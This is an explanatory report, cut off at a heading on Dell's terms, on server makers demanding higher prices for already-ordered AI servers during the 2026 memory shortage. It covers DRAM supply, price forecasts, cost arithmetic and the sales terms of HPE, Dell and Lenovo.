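# AI server makers raising prices after contracts were signed in the 2026 memory shortage

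## How AI servers are bought, and what was reported in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that four large server makers, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro, were asking some customers to pay more for AI servers than they had agreed months earlier. The demands came as delivery approached. ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026), a Swiss account of the report, puts the increases at 25%, 30% and in some cases 45%. The main reason was that DRAM, a computer's working memory, had become scarce and expensive worldwide.

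A server is a computer that many users share over a network, usually from a data centre. A server maker is a company that assembles servers and sells them under its own name. The maker and the buyer agree on a price when they make a deal, and the maker delivers the servers weeks or months later. A repricing is a demand by the maker, before delivery, for more than the agreed price.

Whether a repricing breaks a promise depends on the kind of price the buyer had. A fixed price is a price the seller has promised not to change. An indicative price is an estimate that both sides know may change before delivery. Some contracts have a price that looks fixed but include a repricing clause that lets the seller raise it after the quote or the order.

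### From the memory factory to the data centre

A handful of manufacturers, chiefly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make DRAM. They sell much of it to large customers at memory contract prices, which the two sides negotiate monthly or quarterly. Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors, or GPUs, that do AI computation. The server maker buys DRAM and GPUs from these companies, adds general-purpose processors, circuit boards, networking, power supplies and cooling, then assembles and tests the machine. The buyer may be a bank, a trading firm, a government or a compute rental firm such as CoreWeave or Nscale, which rents out the use of its GPU servers.

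Server makers have much more leverage over their customers than over their suppliers, according to analysts quoted by 杨 (2026) in *AI服务器涨价背后*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. As long as GPUs are short, the chip companies decide who gets how many, and a server maker that quarrels with Nvidia risks its allocation. One of the analysts, Hou Wenjie, said that prices of servers with Nvidia's chips had generally risen by more than 15% in 2026 after Nvidia changed its prices, and that Intel had raised its prices by about 10% that year. So memory, though the largest cause of the increases, is not the only one.

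The four companies in the Financial Times report received about 28% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), from the research firm IDC, puts Dell's share at 13.4%, Supermicro's at 6.1%, Lenovo's at 5.1% and HPE's at 3.5%. Another 53.9% went to contract manufacturers that sell directly to large operators. The biggest cloud companies buy much of their equipment that way, and the reports of November 2026 do not cover those sales.

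The price figures involve two kinds of server. A GPU server is built around graphics processors and does the AI computation. A CPU node is a server in the same cluster that has general-purpose processors but no GPUs, and handles work such as preparing data and running ordinary programs. IDC's nearest category to the CPU node is the "non-accelerated" server, which ships without a GPU or other special-purpose chip. In the second quarter of 2026, the average GPU server sold for nearly $170,200 and the average non-accelerated server for nearly $13,000. But a CPU node can hold a lot of DRAM, and because it has no expensive GPUs, memory makes up a large part of its price.

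### The course of an order

A trading firm that wants several hundred GPU servers for a new data centre can't look up a set price. In *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) explains that configurations differ so much that large purchases go through an inquiry, a quote for the particular project, and then an order or contract. The final price depends on the quote and any special terms or master purchase agreement between the two companies.

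**Quote.** The server maker offers a price and sets a quote validity, the number of days the buyer has to accept it. Dell's standard period is 30 days. If the buyer doesn't accept in time, the quote expires and the next one may be higher. Tom's Hardware's *Dell and Lenovo set to increase server and PC costs* relayed industry reports that Lenovo would let all its open quotes for servers and PCs expire as early as 1 January 2026 and then issue new ones at higher prices, while Dell was considering a rise of 15 to 20%. The customers holding those quotes had not yet ordered at the old price. A quoted price can also change before the quote expires. The version of Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* online in 2024 said in a single sentence that quoted prices remained in effect until the expiry date and that they might change because of shortages or higher manufacturing costs.

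**Order and acceptance.** The buyer answers the quote with a purchase order that refers to it, or signs the seller's own form. This does not yet bind the seller. Dell's *India Commercial Terms of Sale* make every order subject to availability and Dell's acceptance, and use the defined term "Order" only for a document Dell has accepted. Dell's general terms of 2024 also treated shipment as acceptance if Dell had not accepted earlier. Read literally, those terms meant that a buyer who had received no confirmation could wait months with only its own unaccepted offer to buy.

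**Component purchase.** After acceptance, the server maker needs the parts. If it already holds the DRAM, or buys it on the day of the order, it knows its cost. If it buys three months later, it pays the memory contract price at that time, although the server's selling price is already set. Buying everything early would remove this risk, but it ties up a lot of cash, and the parts may not be available. Lenovo's chief financial officer told 刘 that customers would happily queue for two years, but Lenovo could hardly sign two-year contracts any more because it had to protect its cash flow.

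Dell's backlog, the value of the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered, gives an idea of how long orders can wait. 杨 reports that its AI server backlog reached $132.3 billion at the end of its third fiscal quarter, during which it sold $22.0 billion of AI servers. At that pace, the backlog would take six quarters to deliver. Some customers will have asked for late delivery, so this is not an average waiting time, but memory prices can change a lot in much less than six quarters.

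The price increases of November 2026 came after orders were accepted but before they shipped. According to 刘, Dell's American sales terms of 13 November 2026 let the company change the price of an order it has accepted, or cancel the order, at any time before the goods ship. A separate written agreement between Dell and the customer takes precedence.

The period in which the buyer risks a price increase also has no fixed end. Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* (2024) for Malaysia describe delivery dates as estimates. If a contract combines an estimated date with a right to reprice until shipment, a delay means that the machines arrive later and the seller has longer to change the price.

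**Payment.** Business customers used to ask for 30 days to pay. Lenovo's finance chief said some now offer the full price in advance to secure their servers. Lenovo sells to large internet companies on credit, but newer cloud providers must prepay or wait to own the GPUs until their money has arrived. Prepayment gives the server maker cash to buy parts, but it does not necessarily fix the price. 刘 reads Lenovo's published terms as allowing an adjustment even after Lenovo has charged the customer.

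### What the newspapers reported

The Financial Times reported that suppliers demanded higher prices at this late point, months after the price was agreed and when the equipment was nearly ready. *Производители ИИ-серверов начали повышать цены по уже подписанным контрактам* (2026), published the same day in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ, adds that the demands also covered memory modules and network equipment. The suppliers cited the DRAM shortage and a worldwide shortage of printed circuit boards, which forecasters expect to last until 2028. The customers affected included three large trading firms, Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River, all of which are building big data centres.

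One of the newspaper's sources presented the practice as routine. Buyers sign a contract with an indicative price, the source said, and "the price could be arbitrarily high by the time they deliver it". The source had never withdrawn from such a deal. The English wording is from Faisal (2026), *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices*, and Коммерсантъ published the remark in Russian.

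That remark affects how the 45% should be read. If the contract said "indicative", the buyer had only an estimate, and the increase shows how far it was off. Faisal's article, on the small Pakistani news site Paktechstan, opens by describing buyers who had signed fixed-price orders and were then told to pay more or risk losing the hardware. Both situations may well exist. XTX Markets, a British trading firm that is suing Dell in Ireland, says its price was fixed. The only evidence about the other buyers' contracts is the source's word "indicative", which suggests their prices were not fixed.

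Tom's Hardware covered the story on 23 November. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, put two of the findings into one headline: price increases of up to 45% months after contracts were signed, and a memory shortage that "triples memory-heavy CPU node costs". The qualifier "memory-heavy" usefully limits the tripling to machines with an unusual amount of DRAM. The two figures describe different kinds of increase, but a reader who sees them side by side will probably take them for the same kind.

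### Two kinds of increase

The claim that some server prices tripled comes from a single Financial Times source. According to ICTjournal's account, this person estimated that prices had risen by at least 20 to 30% for servers with Nvidia GPUs and had at least tripled for some CPU nodes. These estimates compare the current market price of a machine with the earlier price of a similar one, but the starting date is missing. The 25%, 30% and 45% figures compare two prices for the same order.

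Suppose a server costs $100,000 in January and $130,000 in October. A firm that first asks for a quote in October would pay 30% more than it would have in January, but it can decline the offer. If a firm ordered in January at $100,000 and the server maker demands $130,000 in October, the increase is also 30%, but the firm has planned around the old price and may have raised the money on that basis. Only the second case is a repricing. A market-wide price rise creates pressure for repricing, but it doesn't show how many existing orders server makers repriced or by how much.

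IDC's averages are also market figures. One of them, reported by Stolarski and colleagues, is the average price of a GPU server, which rose 43.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, from about $118,600 to nearly $170,200. This average also rises when customers choose more powerful models, even if no model's price changes, so it does not confirm the headline figure of 45%. The number of GPU servers sold fell by 10.8% over the same year.

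| Figure | What it compares | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 30%, up to 45% | Price demanded near delivery with the agreed price of the same order | Unnamed sources of the Financial Times, in ICTjournal |
| About 11 to 13% | The same, for Dell's demand to XTX Markets | Amounts in the Irish court case, in 刘 |
| At least 20 to 30%, GPU servers | Market price now with an earlier market price, no date given | One unnamed source, in ICTjournal |
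| Tripled or more, some CPU nodes | The same | The same source |
| 43.6%, GPU servers | Average sale price, second quarter of 2026 with a year before | Stolarski and colleagues |
| 33.5%, non-accelerated servers | The same | Stolarski and colleagues |

The last row shows the average price of a server without a GPU rising by only a third, which is compatible with the source's claim that some CPU nodes tripled in price. IDC averages over every such server sold in the world, including plain office servers with modest memory. Its figures also stop in June 2026, whereas the source was talking in November. IDC's figure does show that a tripling was not typical, at least up to June.

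### How much the evidence can bear

Most of the articles trace back to one Financial Times report, so the appearance of the 45% figure in ten articles is not independent confirmation of it. *Dell, HPE, Lenovo начали поднимать цены на серверы после подписания договоров* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, cites the research firm TrendForce, which cites the Financial Times. ICTjournal and Коммерсантъ cite the newspaper directly.

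The figures also differ slightly from one report to the next. In the headline of *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*, for the technology site TechRadar, Amir (2026) writes "by 45%" without "up to", and so presents the highest reported increase as the general one. 杨 attributes the demands only to market talk, says the makers asked for 25 to 45%, and reports that some customers heard of the increase a few weeks after signing orders worth millions. In the other accounts the interval is months. Both intervals could be right for different customers, but 杨 names no source for the shorter one.

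The original figures come from people the Financial Times did not name. None of the accounts gives the number of orders the server makers repriced, the share of their sales affected, or which of the four companies asked for 45%. Buyers with a large, recent grievance are also the most likely to talk to a reporter, so the range is probably skewed towards the worse cases. The one increase supported by court documents, Dell's demand to XTX Markets, is well below the bottom of the range. It does not refute the higher figures, because it is a single case and a very large customer may have had better terms than most.

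Neither buyers nor sellers have published the contracts, which would settle much of what is unclear. Faisal writes that the buyers whom the Financial Times approached did not confirm their terms, that HPE and Supermicro declined to comment, and that Dell and Lenovo did not respond to repeated requests. ICTjournal and Коммерсантъ omit these details, so Faisal's article is the only source for them. When 刘 published on 24 November, none of the four companies had responded in public. 杨 put questions to several makers, including Lenovo and Dell, and had no useful answer by 2 December. The closest to a comment came from Zhou Tao, who runs Lenovo's server business in China. Zhou did not discuss any particular order, but told reporters that hardware costs had been rising all along and that supply would stay tight for at least another year.

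## Why memory prices tripled the cost of some servers and not others

The shortage behind these demands began in 2025. If forecasts from the research firm TrendForce hold, server DRAM will cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in mid-2025. The effect on a server's price depends mainly on how much of its cost was memory to begin with. A CPU node full of DRAM can triple in cost while a GPU server goes up by a quarter.

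### Why DRAM ran short

AI servers contain two kinds of DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits in the same package as the GPU and feeds it data. The rest, called conventional DRAM, includes RDIMMs, the memory modules on a server's main board that serve the general-purpose processors. Manufacturers make both kinds from silicon wafers, but HBM takes up roughly four times the wafer area for the same amount of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. A manufacturer that switches 10 wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM therefore gets only about a quarter as much memory from them.

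Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*, written in late 2025 from almost 40 interviews, traces the move to HBM to the rush for AI data centres after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Cheap DRAM from Chinese rivals gave Samsung and SK Hynix another reason to concentrate on more profitable products. Demand for conventional DRAM then rose as many older data centres and PCs came due for replacement and smartphones sold better than expected. Suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024, but only two to four weeks in October 2025. That month Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to two people briefed on the talks.

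The profits on HBM explain how the shortage started better than why it lasted. By the second quarter of 2026, HBM sold for about the same price as conventional DRAM but cost roughly three times as much to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). A manufacturer that looked only at that quarter's profit would have moved wafers back to conventional DRAM. But servers also needed much more conventional memory than before. AI agents run much of their work on ordinary processors, and as these became easier to get in the autumn of 2026, cloud companies and server makers bought more RDIMMs to go with them, as Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports from TrendForce's research.

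New factories can't relieve the shortage quickly. A memory executive told Reuters that new capacity takes at least two years to build, and that manufacturers fear it will stand idle if the boom passes. TrendForce (2025) found in November 2025 that the industry had little cleanroom space left for new machines. Samsung and SK Hynix could expand slightly, but Micron had to wait for a new American factory that would not open before 2027, so higher investment would add little supply in 2026. A year later the manufacturers still expected a long shortage. Samsung told investors that it would last through 2028, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026).

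The biggest buyers have protected themselves with long-term agreements, which reserve supply for several years and sometimes limit price increases. ICTjournal mentions contracts of five years or more. According to 권, SK Hynix said in October 2026 that agreements it had signed or was negotiating would take nearly all its DRAM and HBM until 2029. These agreements don't add to the supply of memory, so they leave less for the rest of the market. After several American cloud companies had signed theirs, TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (July 2026) predicted that further increases would fall mostly on customers without an agreement, and on anything other customers bought beyond what their agreements covered.

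Smaller buyers were at a disadvantage even before that. In late 2025 the largest American and Chinese cloud companies received about 70% of the server DRAM they ordered, while smaller equipment makers received 35 to 40%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Server DRAM prices surge up to 50% as AI-induced memory shortage*, which cites the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. The four server makers in the Financial Times report are large customers, but they compete for memory with even larger cloud companies. 刘 writes that server makers are now extending their own long-term agreements with chip and memory suppliers.

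It is less clear whether total supply is growing or shrinking. Industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing as manufacturers expanded and adopted denser chips, according to *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (Yicai, 1 December 2026). Both could be true if Han's sources meant the memory left over for buyers without long-term agreements. A fall of up to half in the whole industry's output would be hard to reconcile with third-quarter DRAM revenue, which grew faster than prices, rising 24.5% from the previous quarter to more than $192.6 billion.

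### Prices from late 2025 to December 2026

TrendForce estimates how much memory contract prices change from one quarter to the next. It gives its estimates as ranges and publishes most of them before or during the quarter, while buyers and sellers are still negotiating.

The early forecasts were much too low. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (29 October 2025) raised the forecast price increase for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. Prices actually rose 53–58%, compared with about 35% in the worst quarters of earlier shortages, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. EMSNow reported that TrendForce first forecast a 55–60% increase for the first quarter of 2026 and soon raised that to 90–95%. The second-quarter forecast is from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases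 in 2Q26* (2026), and the 2027 estimates are from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter, conventional DRAM | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53–58% (DRAM in general) | Given after the quarter ended | I-Connect007 |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | Forecast, raised during the quarter | EMSNow |
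| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | Forecast | TrendForce |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | Estimate | Evertiq |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | Forecast | Evertiq, Yicai |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | Forecast | EconoTimes |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | Forecast | EconoTimes |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% each | Forecast | EconoTimes |

A server maker might have agreed a price in October 2025 for a machine whose cost was half memory, planning to buy the memory a quarter later. A 13% rise in DRAM prices, the top of the original forecast, would have added 6.5% to the cost of the machine, but a 55% rise added 27.5%. Even a careful seller using the best published forecast could have badly underpriced that order.

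Four other price series appear in reports on the server increases, and they measure different things.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) reports that the contract price of server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025. In August, TrendForce forecast a further rise of about 270% during 2026. That would multiply the price by 3.7, bringing it to about 6.1 times its mid-2025 level (1.64 × 3.7). The forecast is consistent with the table, where the quarterly increases for 2026 compound to a multiple of between 3.7 and 4.3.

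J.P. Morgan estimated that DRAM prices would rise by more than 400% between early 2024 and the end of 2026, to over five times their starting level, ICTjournal reports. The estimate dates from August, so it too is partly a forecast. The multiple is lower than TrendForce's only if the rise is little more than 400%. HBM could account for such a gap, because the estimate covers all DRAM and HBM prices moved less early in the shortage. In the fourth quarter of 2025, SK Hynix's average selling price rose by around 25%, against about 40% at Samsung. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* attributes the difference to SK Hynix's larger share of HBM.

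On 2 December 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the price of DRAM had more than doubled since the end of 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026). This actual increase is well below the 3.7-fold rise that TrendForce expected for server DRAM, although "more than double" sets no upper limit, and the two firms may be tracking different products.

The spot price of memory is what a buyer pays on the open market for immediate delivery. In July 2026, server DRAM cost 146% more on the spot market than under contract, according to DIGITIMES's *樣品也吃緊 伺服器DRAM現貨價較合約價飆升146%* (2026). So a server maker that ran out of contract supply that month and bought on the spot market would have paid almost two and a half times the contract price.

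The averages also combine contract customers whose prices rise at different rates. Price limits in long-term agreements apply to nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to the Yicai item. TrendForce expects an average rise of 10–15% for the fourth quarter of 2026. For example, if the protected half of the market paid 5% more, the other half would have to pay 20% more for the average to be 12.5%, the midpoint of that range. A server maker without a price limit can therefore face a much larger increase than the published average.

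By late November the outlook had weakened a little. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reported that suppliers and buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because of American policy and doubts about how Nvidia would finance the smaller AI cloud companies. TrendForce's main scenario has the first broad fall in conventional DRAM contract prices in the first quarter of 2028, and its pessimistic scenario has it in the last quarter of 2027. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) notes that prices are still rising when the increases get smaller. A company that renews its memory contract every quarter in 2027 may therefore pay more each time.

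### From the price of memory to the cost of a server

Suppose memory makes up a share *s* of a server's original cost, and the price of memory is then *m* times what it was. The rest of the cost, 1 − *s*, stays the same, and the memory part becomes *s* × *m*. The new cost as a multiple of the old one is

(1 − *s*) + *sm* = 1 + *s*(*m* − 1).

With *m* = 5, the lower limit of J.P. Morgan's estimate, the cost of a node triples if memory was half of it (1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3). The cost of a GPU server rises by 20% if memory was 5% of it, and by 30% if memory was 7.5%. These results match the estimates from the Financial Times's source for both kinds of server, so one increase in memory prices could have caused both cost increases. But the 5 to 7.5% share comes from working backwards from the source's estimate, and a GPU server with more DRAM, or a different value of *m*, would give another result.

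The contract price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 module, the current standard type, rose from $149 in September 2025 to $239 about two months later, according to Reuters figures in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung raised memory chip prices by up to 60% since September*. One terabyte of memory takes 32 of these modules, which cost $4,768 in September and $7,648 in November. If the price then rose by the 270% that TrendForce forecast for 2026, they would cost about $28,300 at the end of 2026. The total cost of a node with this memory and $5,000 of other parts would go from about $9,800 to $33,300, or 3.4 times as much. The $5,000 is an invented figure, but the configuration is not unusual.

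For a GPU server, *s* covers only the DRAM that the server maker buys separately. The HBM is already in the GPU package, so the server maker pays for it through Nvidia's GPU price. More expensive HBM therefore affects the server maker only if Nvidia raises that price. The effect can then be larger than that of all the RDIMMs, because GPUs account for so much of the machine's cost.

#### What the formula leaves out

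The formula assumes that all other costs stay constant, and in 2026 they did not. Other components go in the same way, each with its own share and its own multiple:

1 + *s*₁(*m*₁ − 1) + *s*₂(*m*₂ − 1) + …

Flash storage, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, is the most important of these for a CPU node. TrendForce estimated that prices of solid-state drives for business use rose about 35% in the second half of 2025 and forecast a further 235% rise in 2026, which together would bring them to 4.5 times the original price. A node can therefore almost triple in cost even if DRAM was well under half of the original cost. If DRAM was 30% and flash 10%, and DRAM rises to six times its old price and flash to 4.5 times, the node costs 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.85 times as much as before.

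Circuit boards, which the suppliers also said were in short supply, have reportedly become more expensive too, though it is unclear by how much. If boards were 4% of a server's original cost, a doubling of their price would add 4 percentage points to the server's cost increase. That would be small for a server whose cost tripled, but noticeable for a GPU server that was going up by 20%.

The formula also gives the percentage increase in the server maker's cost, which matches the increase in the customer's price only if the maker raises its price in proportion. And the formula assumes that the machine keeps the same amount of memory, which buyers have begun to change. TrendForce noted in July that some systems had moved from 96 and 128 gigabyte modules to 32 and 64 gigabyte ones, partly to save money.

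#### Why today's share gives the wrong answer

According to 刘, HPE executives have said on an earnings call that DRAM and flash storage make up more than half of the material cost of a traditional server, meaning one without GPUs. This does not show that traditional servers have tripled in cost, even though the formula gives that result with *s* = 50% and *m* = 5.

That calculation is wrong because HPE was describing memory's share of the cost after prices had risen, and *s* is the share before. If a server now costs $100, including $50 of memory, and memory prices have risen fivefold, the same memory used to cost $10. The other $50 has not changed, so the server used to cost $60 and its cost has risen only 1.67-fold. Memory's original share was $10 out of $60, or 17%, and the formula gives the right answer with that value.

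If memory prices have risen by a factor of *m* and memory is now a share *c* of a server's cost, the total cost has been multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c*/*m*). If *c* is one half, the total cannot have doubled, however far memory prices rise, because the other half of today's cost is parts whose prices have not changed. For memory alone to have tripled a server's cost, it must now make up more than two thirds of that cost, or 83% if *m* = 5. HPE's "more than half" describes traditional servers in general. The cost of a server near that figure would have risen by well under a factor of three, but memory's share can be far higher in a memory-heavy node.

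IDC's average prices offer a rough check. TrendForce's rates compound to a roughly fivefold rise in memory prices between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If memory made up half of a server's cost by then, the server should have cost 67% more to build than a year earlier, but IDC's average price for servers without GPUs rose by 33.5%. Several things could explain the gap. HPE's customers may buy more memory than average, and HPE's figure includes flash, whose price had risen less. Many servers shipped in the second quarter of 2026 contained memory bought earlier or were sold at prices agreed earlier. Some buyers had also chosen smaller modules.

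#### The date of the order

For an order a server maker has already accepted, *m* should cover only the time between agreeing the price and buying the memory. A fivefold rise since 2024 is therefore of little use in assessing a contract signed in the summer of 2026. The next table shows how much more expensive conventional DRAM would be in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the quarter of the order, based on multiplying TrendForce's quarterly rates. Here *s* is memory's share of the cost on the day of the order.

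| Quarter of the order | DRAM price in Q4 2026 as a multiple | Rise in cost if memory was 10% | Rise in cost if memory was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 3.7 to 4.3 | 27 to 33% | 137 to 166% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 10 to 12% | 48 to 61% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.24 to 1.36 | 2 to 4% | 12 to 18% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.10 to 1.15 | 1 to 2% | 5 to 8% |

DRAM prices rose most in the first two quarters of 2026, so how much of a server's price increase memory can explain depends heavily on when the server was ordered. For an order from the third quarter of 2026, average DRAM contract prices could not explain any increase in the reported range of 25 to 45%, even if memory were the server's entire cost. A server maker without contract supply could still have faced such an increase, since it might have quoted at one memory price and then had to buy at a much higher one. For an order from late 2025, memory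 could explain an increase in that range even if it were only a modest share of the server's cost. The Financial Times's sources said prices had been agreed "months" earlier, and memory can explain a larger increase if that means ten months rather than four.

### Nvidia's systems for 2027

On 22 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that some of Nvidia's largest customers had received notice that servers with its AI chips would cost over 15% more in many cases, starting with systems shipped early in 2027. The increase would depend on the chip generation and the amount of memory, and would affect both of Nvidia's newest systems, Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) relies on unnamed people familiar with the process.

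Ford and King write that the notice came from the companies that assemble servers under contract for operators such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) also attributes the warnings to the assemblers. Many readers will have thought Nvidia sent the notice. Tom's Hardware first wrote that Nvidia had told its customers, then a paragraph later attributed the notice to the companies that build the servers. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It may well have raised its own prices to the assemblers first, and Ford and King treat the increase as a sign that Nvidia could not hold prices down, but they do not describe any notice from Nvidia.

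These assemblers are the contract manufacturers that sell directly to the big cloud companies, so the notice concerns a different part of the market from the demands by Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. Bloomberg's evidence covers only some of the largest customers, though The Next Web claims that the increases reach every buyer, including the AI "gigafactories" planned in Europe. The Chinese analyst who said in December that Nvidia servers had gone up by more than 15% during 2026 may have been referring to this notice, in which case the analyst dated the increase too early.

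It is unclear whether the notice covers existing orders, because Ford and King give the shipment date from which the new prices apply but no order date. Taken literally, the notice would raise the price of a system ordered in June 2026 for delivery in February 2027. If that price had been fixed, the increase would be a repricing of the kind the Financial Times described three months later. But the notice may apply only to new orders, or the earlier orders may have left the price open until shipment. Customers had probably ordered some of the affected machines before August, since large systems take a long time to deliver. Those customers heard about the increase four months or more before delivery, while some of the trading firms heard when their equipment was nearly ready.

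The quarterly forecasts for conventional DRAM don't easily explain a 15% increase. They add up to a rise of 16 to 27% from the third quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. If conventional memory were a fifth of a system's cost, that would raise the total by only 3 to 5%. HBM is a more likely cause. TrendForce wrote in August that HBM contract prices could rise by 70 to 140% in 2027. That would add 7 to 14% to a system's cost if HBM were 10% of it, and 14 to 28% if HBM were 20%. The assemblers or Nvidia may also have been catching up on earlier increases they had not yet passed on.

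A Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and Nvidia's NVL72 system puts 72 of these GPUs in one rack, or equipment cabinet. TrendForce estimates that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes. The HBM in one rack would then cost between $500,000 and $910,000, so the uncertainty in the price of that one component amounts to about $400,000 per rack.

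Buyers can limit the increase by accepting less memory. In its August analysis, TrendForce suggested that cloud companies might reduce the memory in each system so they could still afford the number of AI chips they wanted. The memory in an Nvidia rack would reportedly fall from about 55 terabytes to 28. A Vera Rubin rack has more than 20 terabytes of HBM built into its GPU packages, so the cut presumably affects the separate memory used by the CPUs.

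If memory originally makes up a share *s* of a system's cost, its price rises to *m* times the original, and the system keeps only a fraction *q* of it, the total cost is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*qm* − 1). Going from 55 to 28 terabytes makes *q* about 0.51. If the price per terabyte then doubled, the buyer would spend about the same on memory but get about half as much. Comparing rack prices alone would miss this reduction. For a customer whose programs need the original 55 terabytes, a 15% higher price for a rack with less memory is effectively an increase of more than 15%.

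## What the sales terms of HPE, Dell and Lenovo allow

When memory prices rise, a server maker's sales contract determines who pays the extra cost. The price increases that Lenovo and Dell were reportedly planning in late 2025 applied to new quotes. By November 2026, HPE, Dell and Lenovo all had terms that also let them raise prices after an order was placed. The Financial Times report included a fourth company, Supermicro, which 刘's review of published sales terms does not cover.

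### HPE's three changes in 2026

In a letter to its resellers on 5 February 2026, HPE cut quote validity from 30 days to 14, except for the public sector and some other kinds of sale, and reserved the right to change the price of a server order until the day of shipment. The same right applied to GreenLake, HPE's service for equipment that customers pay for as they use it. Woodburn (2026) printed the letter in *HPE tweaks Ts & Cs to enable price adjustments*, an article for the British trade site IT Channel Oxygen. One reseller told Woodburn they had never known a supplier to be unable to guarantee a price even after the order was placed.

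For a large buyer, HPE's right to reprice orders mattered more than the shorter quotes, because the buyer may already have borrowed the money and prepared the building when HPE changes the price. A buyer that misses a 14-day quote deadline can still decline the new price.

HPE gave more than one account of when it would use the right. The letter included no condition. On an earnings call in March, chief executive Antonio Neri described a right to reprice existing orders "for commodity cost increases between quoting and shipment", according to *HPE CEO Antonio Neri* in CRN, an American trade publication for resellers. In a statement in CRN's *HPE Warns Partners Of ‘Price Adjustments’ On Server, GreenLake Orders*, HPE said it expected to change prices only in rare cases, when the cost increase it had already forecast changed materially.

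The last version would significantly change the bill. Suppose the memory for an order costs $50,000 on the day of the quote, and HPE includes a forecast rise of 10% in its price. If memory prices then rise by 15%, the customer should owe another $2,500, because the quote already includes $5,000 of the $7,500 increase. But the customer can't check this unless HPE discloses its forecast.

IT Channel Oxygen's *HPE CEO likens post-PO repricing policy to ‘surcharge’* (2026) reports that Neri also likened the policy to a surcharge and said customers "all understand". The comparison is generous to HPE, because a typical fuel surcharge follows a published formula and falls when fuel gets cheaper, whereas the right Neri described covers only increases.

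In return, customers and resellers could cancel until shipment, and so could HPE. Bob Panos, who runs the Illinois reseller American Digital, asked what would happen if a customer ordered within the 14 days and HPE added $5,000 the day before shipping. HPE told CRN that the reseller and the customer could cancel. Panos thought this was a fair trade. The right to cancel is less useful in a shortage, because a buyer that cancels loses its place in the queue and other makers have probably raised their prices too.

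When a customer buys through a reseller, its contract is with the reseller. If that contract fixes the price and HPE then asks the reseller for $5,000 more, the reseller must either pay the difference itself or cancel with HPE and break its contract with the customer. One reseller said such increases were often "legally impossible" to pass on (Woodburn 2026, *‘Often legally impossible to pass on’*).

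#### The June and August reversals

In June HPE restored 30-day validity for new server, storage and GreenLake Flex quotes. Neil MacDonald, who runs its server business, said component costs were still rising, but more slowly, according to CRN's *HPE Extends Price Quote Validity To 30 Days*. TrendForce's figures also show the rise in DRAM prices slowing sharply in the third quarter. Resellers had also complained that many companies couldn't get a purchase approved in 14 days. The change gave customers more time to order, but HPE could still raise the price after they ordered.

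HPE partly gave up that right in early August, when it restored price protection for smaller orders. Price protection is a promise not to change the price between confirming an order and shipping it. According to 刘, the limit is $1 million net and the policy is for orders placed through resellers. The policy covers servers, storage and GreenLake Flex. Charlie Tunley, who manages HPE's resellers in Britain and several other markets, said work with suppliers had given the company better control of its costs, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *‘We’re one of the first’* (2026).

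The limit leaves most AI purchases unprotected. At IDC's average price of nearly $170,200 for a GPU server, five servers cost about $851,000, but six cost $1.02 million and exceed the limit. A company can buy 76 servers without GPUs, at $13,000 each, and stay under it, but a trading firm building a data centre will exceed it many times over. The protection also began with deals made in August, so it did not help customers waiting for machines they had ordered in the spring.

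### Dell's older clause and its newer one

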